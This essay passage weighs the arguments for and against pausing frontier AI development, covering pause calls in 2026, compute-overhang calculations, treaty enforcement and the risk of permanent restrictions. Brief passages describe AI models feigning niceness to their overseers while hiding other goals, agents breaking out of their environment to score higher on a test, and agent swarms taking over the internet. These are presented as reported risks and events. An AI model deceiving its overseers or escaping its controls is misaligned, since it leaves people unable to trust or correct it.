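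The halts of 2026 fit the more hopeful view slightly better. People did not lose patience after OpenAI paused training following the July breach, and Anthropic delayed a model four months later. But each halt was brief, involved a single company, and required far less sacrifice than the pause either side had in mind.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause, for a reason close to Shulman's. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and said that AI might eventually design its own successors. Anthropic promised to help develop ways for companies to verify that others had stopped, and expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

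It did not propose to stop before then. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause needs several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that someone has to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build. "We don't have that long," they added. OpenAI took a different position that week. Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that OpenAI wanted democratic governments to make the rules and did not want any one company or interest group to decide the pace.

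In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) covered the statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. According to Axios, Altman had also begun to say that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

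Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depended on others.

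Amodei's explanation is the clearest support for the researcher's prediction that the will to pause would grow with evidence. He had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI and because of the OpenAI breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet. He still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense, because learning about alignment from the models of that time was like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he thought that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

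There are reasons to discount this a little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race between companies was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but noted that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The researcher had also predicted that a stronger will to pause would lead to a longer pause, and so far companies have stopped only briefly.

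Manheim's warning has held up at least as well. When the will to pause came, there was no way to carry one out, and the July signatories gave that as their reason for writing. This supports starting on an agreement years before anyone needs it, though it doesn't prove that Manheim's ban would have worked. When Amodei published his September essay, White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world still stuck on how to balance safety and innovation. By November, Amodei could point to White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than a body that can refuse permission to train a model.

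## Would a pause of either kind do more harm than good?

Belrose thought a pause could make catastrophe more likely even if AI was dangerous. She considered the kind of pause governments would probably enact, which she expected to cover only some Western countries and not restrict computer hardware. She argued that it would confine safety researchers to weak models, risk a fast takeoff when it ended, and push development towards less careful people and countries.

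Belrose also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Elmore replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that Belrose could have ended her argument there, because the burden of proof was the crux of their disagreement.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. Belrose argued that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would interrupt this process, because researchers could test ideas only on models that already behaved fairly well. As evidence, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. She thought that work achieved very little and left misleading ideas behind.

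One of her examples was Stuart Russell's research on designing AI systems as assistants. She said this research was widely seen as irrelevant to modern AI, citing Rohin Shah and Alex Turner. Shah replied in the comments that he did not hold this view, while Turner said he more or less did when another commenter asked him.

A bigger weakness in the comparison with the years before 2020 is that very few people worked on alignment then, while a pause in 2023 would have left a much larger field with GPT-4 to study. One commenter thought GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, and the few alignment researchers whom Alexander asked said they still had plenty of work to do on it. Belrose expected research to get considerably worse during a pause, but not to return to pure theory.

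Belrose also hoped that well-tested models would help researchers align the next generation, and a pause would delay this. Amodei's later view that researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of 2023 supports her point, though it is a better argument for pausing later than for never pausing.

### How large would the overhang be?

Belrose believed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs. She expected progress to be gradual by default, because companies get diminishing returns from adding computing power, but feared a pause would interrupt this gradual progress.

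Her argument assumes that chip research continues. Most pause proposals didn't restrict it, and doing so would be politically much harder because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar could buy on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money buys 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computation after a pause of *t* years, which is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose thought that a gradual phase-out would make the jump smaller but not eliminate it, and she doubted that politicians would manage one.

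The same formula gives a much smaller overhang for a short pause. The table also shows the gain from better algorithms, assuming they halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated that rate for computer vision, with wide uncertainty.

| Length of pause | Gain from cheaper hardware | Gain from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15-fold | 1.6-fold |
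| 2 years | 1.7-fold | 6-fold |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 10 years | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |

On these figures, most of the overhang comes from algorithms, which Belrose's calculation leaves out. The figures in the last column are probably too high for a long pause, because researchers would have no new frontier models to test their ideas on. However, Alexander expected this to slow them only slightly.

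Companies might also stockpile chips during a pause. These would add to the overhang beyond what Belrose calculated, since that calculation covers only what each dollar buys. But if the pause looked likely to last, companies might have no reason to buy the chips.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of how suddenly AI would improve after a pause. In one, a company quickly catches up with where it would have been after resuming work, which causes a jump in AI progress but restores the company's lead. In the other, it resumes at its old pace, so a one-year pause leaves it a year behind but causes no jump. The truth is probably somewhere in between. This matters for Belrose's case because a pause could cause some of each harm, the jump and the lost lead, but not both in full.

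An overhang also doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful. It may only make the pause less helpful than it seems, and *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often fail to say which they mean. Belrose's argument depended on the stronger claim, that an overhang makes a pause harmful.

A commenter on her essay suggested reducing the problem with a high ceiling on training compute. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a training run of 10³⁰ operations, a ceiling of 10²⁸ would still delay it but would be much harder to evade than a ceiling of 10²³. The commenter proposed starting at about 10²⁶ and doubling the ceiling every year. Developers might eventually reach powerful AI under such a ceiling through better algorithms, and governments would then never have to lift it and release the overhang.

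### Would a pause help less careful developers?

Belrose thought a treaty covering every important country was very unlikely, because each country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. If only some countries paused, she expected their least cautious researchers to work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, and illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad. As the other countries caught up, political pressure would build to end the pause quickly, which would make a sudden jump more likely.

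In the comments, Gerald Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and immediately useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and human cloning, but admitted neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. CFCs had substitutes, though more expensive ones, but it is hard to see what would replace a general AI system. They also disagreed about nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite treaties that slowed their spread. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than his nuclear analogy implied.

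Supporters of a pause usually answer that they want a mutual one. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter suggests that the United States and China agree in advance on a red line that would start a pause and green lines that would end it. The piece also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. Alexander added that governments can negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others do.

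This is a good answer to anyone who thinks campaigners want America to stop alone. But Belrose worried that a campaign for a global pause might only partly succeed. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply to a more recent opponent of pauses, summarises Leicht's similar view that a "second best" pause is more likely than a good one and would be worse than nothing, partly because it would be unilateral.

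A partial pause does more damage if rivals are close behind. In 2023 Alexander wrote that China had so far only copied American advances. The supporter in his later dialogue still thinks China is losing the race, which would give China a stronger reason than America to agree to a pause. Alexander's rule is that a surgical pause should last slightly less than the lead over rivals, so as China catches up, America could safely pause alone for less time.

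### Does optimism about alignment decide the question?

Belrose's optimism rested partly on what she called the white box argument. Parents cannot see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably well. AI developers can read and change every number in a neural network. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to all those numbers would most improve the model's performance, then makes that change. Belrose thought a model could hardly hide a murderous plan from this process, because the calculation covers everything inside the model. Training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plan does not improve the ratings people give the model, so training should remove it.

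Several commenters objected that being able to read a model's parameters doesn't mean understanding them. One compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Belrose replied that running gradient descent costs almost nothing and was enough for "good-enough alignment", whether or not anyone understood the result.

But gradient descent corrects a model based on how it performs in training. *Pause For Thought* reports that Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others warned that a model might learn to be nice to the people with power over it while keeping other goals. It would get the same ratings as a sincere model. Another commenter pointed out that training rewards planning, and that a very good planner might work out for itself that betrayal was useful.

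Belrose answered that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalise. She preferred this framing because researchers can test it. But they can't safely test the situation that matters most, in which a model is able to seize power. OpenAI's breach in July 2026 is some evidence that good behaviour does not always continue in new situations, though agents that break out to score higher on a test are very different from agents with a secret plan.

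The anonymous researcher did not understand why optimism about alignment mattered, because the question is whether a pause leads to a better outcome than no pause. Belrose told a commenter who raised the same point that optimism lowers the expected benefits of a pause, so the side effects count for more.

Each of them is right in a different case, as simple algebra shows. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI without a pause. Suppose extra research during a pause removes a share *r* of that risk, overhang adds a share *h*, and the pause creates a separate risk *k* of something equally bad, such as permanent tyranny. The pause then lowers total risk by *p*(*r* − *h*) − *k*. Optimism about alignment means a smaller *p*, which shrinks the benefit of research and the harm from overhang in the same proportion. It can therefore change whether a pause does more good than harm only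 if *k* is above zero.

For Belrose, *k* was very large. She put *p* at 1–2%, but thought a successful global pause would carry a roughly 30–40% chance of tyranny. With those numbers, even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would do far more harm than good. But someone who shared her optimism about alignment and put the risk of tyranny at 0.1% could reasonably support the same pause.

### Do the harms weigh less on a conditional pause?

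The anonymous researcher weakly agreed with Belrose that an immediate pause would be bad, because it would create an overhang and help less cautious developers. The researcher thought these problems would be much smaller for a conditional pause, which would come when progress was slower, be meant as temporary, and have enough support to be easier to enforce on everyone.

Progress may well be faster by the time of a late pause, because AI has begun to help build AI. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that AI able to speed up safety research could speed up capabilities research even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Such AI would also make secret research harder to catch if it let one person in a garage do what once took a team of PhDs. Overhang might therefore build up faster during a late pause than it would have during one in 2023.

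Keeping the pause short would help a lot, as the table shows. But nobody can promise how soon a developer will have enough evidence of safety to end it.

Wide support is a better reason, although a rule is easier to support before anyone has to give something up for it, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise showed. Even Belrose said in the comments that regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities "sounds good to me". She thought these targeted measures could plausibly reduce the risk of catastrophe without many side effects. Such regulation wouldn't necessarily force anyone to stop, but her openness to it puts her much closer to the researcher than her essay suggests.

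### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Barnett worried that a pause might last too long. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would impose legal limits that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. The United States never banned new plants, yet its nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. Barnett thought overhang would make an AI pause especially hard to end, since people would expect a jump in AI capabilities and hesitate to lift the pause.

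Enforcement would also become harder every year. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, prices would have to halve about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to undo the increase, which would take 7 to 10 years at the historical rate. Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they halved the computation needed for training every nine months while hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, training would return to its old cost in less than two years. Even if hardware stopped improving, it would take only two and a half years.

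Eventually small groups could afford to train dangerous systems, and governments would have to monitor all of these groups. They might also have to suppress research papers, because much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and shared ideas. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that.

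The anonymous researcher agreed about the evidence, but argued that governments could ban research on chips and algorithms, which seemed far easier than building a police state. The calculation above suggests that the ban on algorithm research would matter more, but it would also be harder to enforce, because people can develop new algorithms without a factory.

Barnett's argument also applies to a conditional pause, because it concerns how a pause ends. He thought proving that an AI is not hiding its intentions might take decades, whatever started the pause. Karnofsky, who supported conditional commitments, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the right length for a pause, or for a series of pauses with small advances between them, might be "decades or more". A conditional pause would also run into the enforcement problem sooner, because training would already be cheaper when the pause began.

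A pause would be easier to exit under the researcher's proposal than under Barnett's version, because a developer has to show only that the risk in question will not arise. If the worry is that criminals will use a model, better security and filters might be enough. If the worry is that the model has hidden aims, Barnett's objection fully applies.

### Would a treaty be too strong or too weak?

Manheim replied in his second essay that treaties usually fail by being too weak, because countries refuse to sign them, ignore parts of them or agree to rules that do too little. He compared his proposal to building regulations, under which inspectors approve the plans before construction and check the building before anyone uses it. If countries outside the treaty raced ahead, he argued, its members could relax the rules, and governments would not keep enforcing a treaty they all considered pointless.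 He found it bizarre to think that negotiations could turn into a global dictatorship without anyone noticing and stopping it.

Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that governments were more likely than he had thought to adopt a naive fixed-length pause, which he considered harmful. But he still did not believe that a policy would last indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. That is probably right, but a pause could also last because people never agreed that the danger had passed.

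Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship "silly", since voters would turn against a treaty once it interfered with their laptops. He was less sure about the worry that regulation would gradually stop AI development. He noted that California had nearly stopped building houses, which people a century ago might have thought impossible without a police state. Barnett replied by email that housing rules can tolerate exceptions, whereas a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. Alexander's intuition was that regulation could not hold AI back for decades, but he settled on "maybe" because governments can so easily ban things just by making them annoying.

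Barnett's nuclear examples support Alexander here, since neither Germany nor the United States needed a police state to restrict nuclear power for years. But each country restricted only its own industry. A very long pause is therefore easier to imagine in one country than worldwide, and a national pause would bring back Belrose's problem of less careful rivals.

Both men thought that never building AI would be harmful. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at roughly 20%, but thought that without AI, the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century was more than 50%. He was still willing to try a short, carefully designed pause.

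Barnett has since moved further away from pausing. In 2023 he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good, and was sympathetic to licences and compulsory insurance for AI companies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a prominent book predicting human extinction from AI offered little evidence. Barnett (2026) defended faster AI progress in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, mainly because it would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He has added in forum comments that adequate safety measures should accompany faster progress.

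*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post against pausing, compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may come to drive nearly all economic growth. A commenter replied that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year as people adapted it to robotics and other uses. The author doubted that. If the author is right, each year of a pause would forgo more growth the later the pause starts. The argument therefore counts against any pause, but perhaps most against a late one, and the anonymous researcher did not list this disadvantage of waiting.
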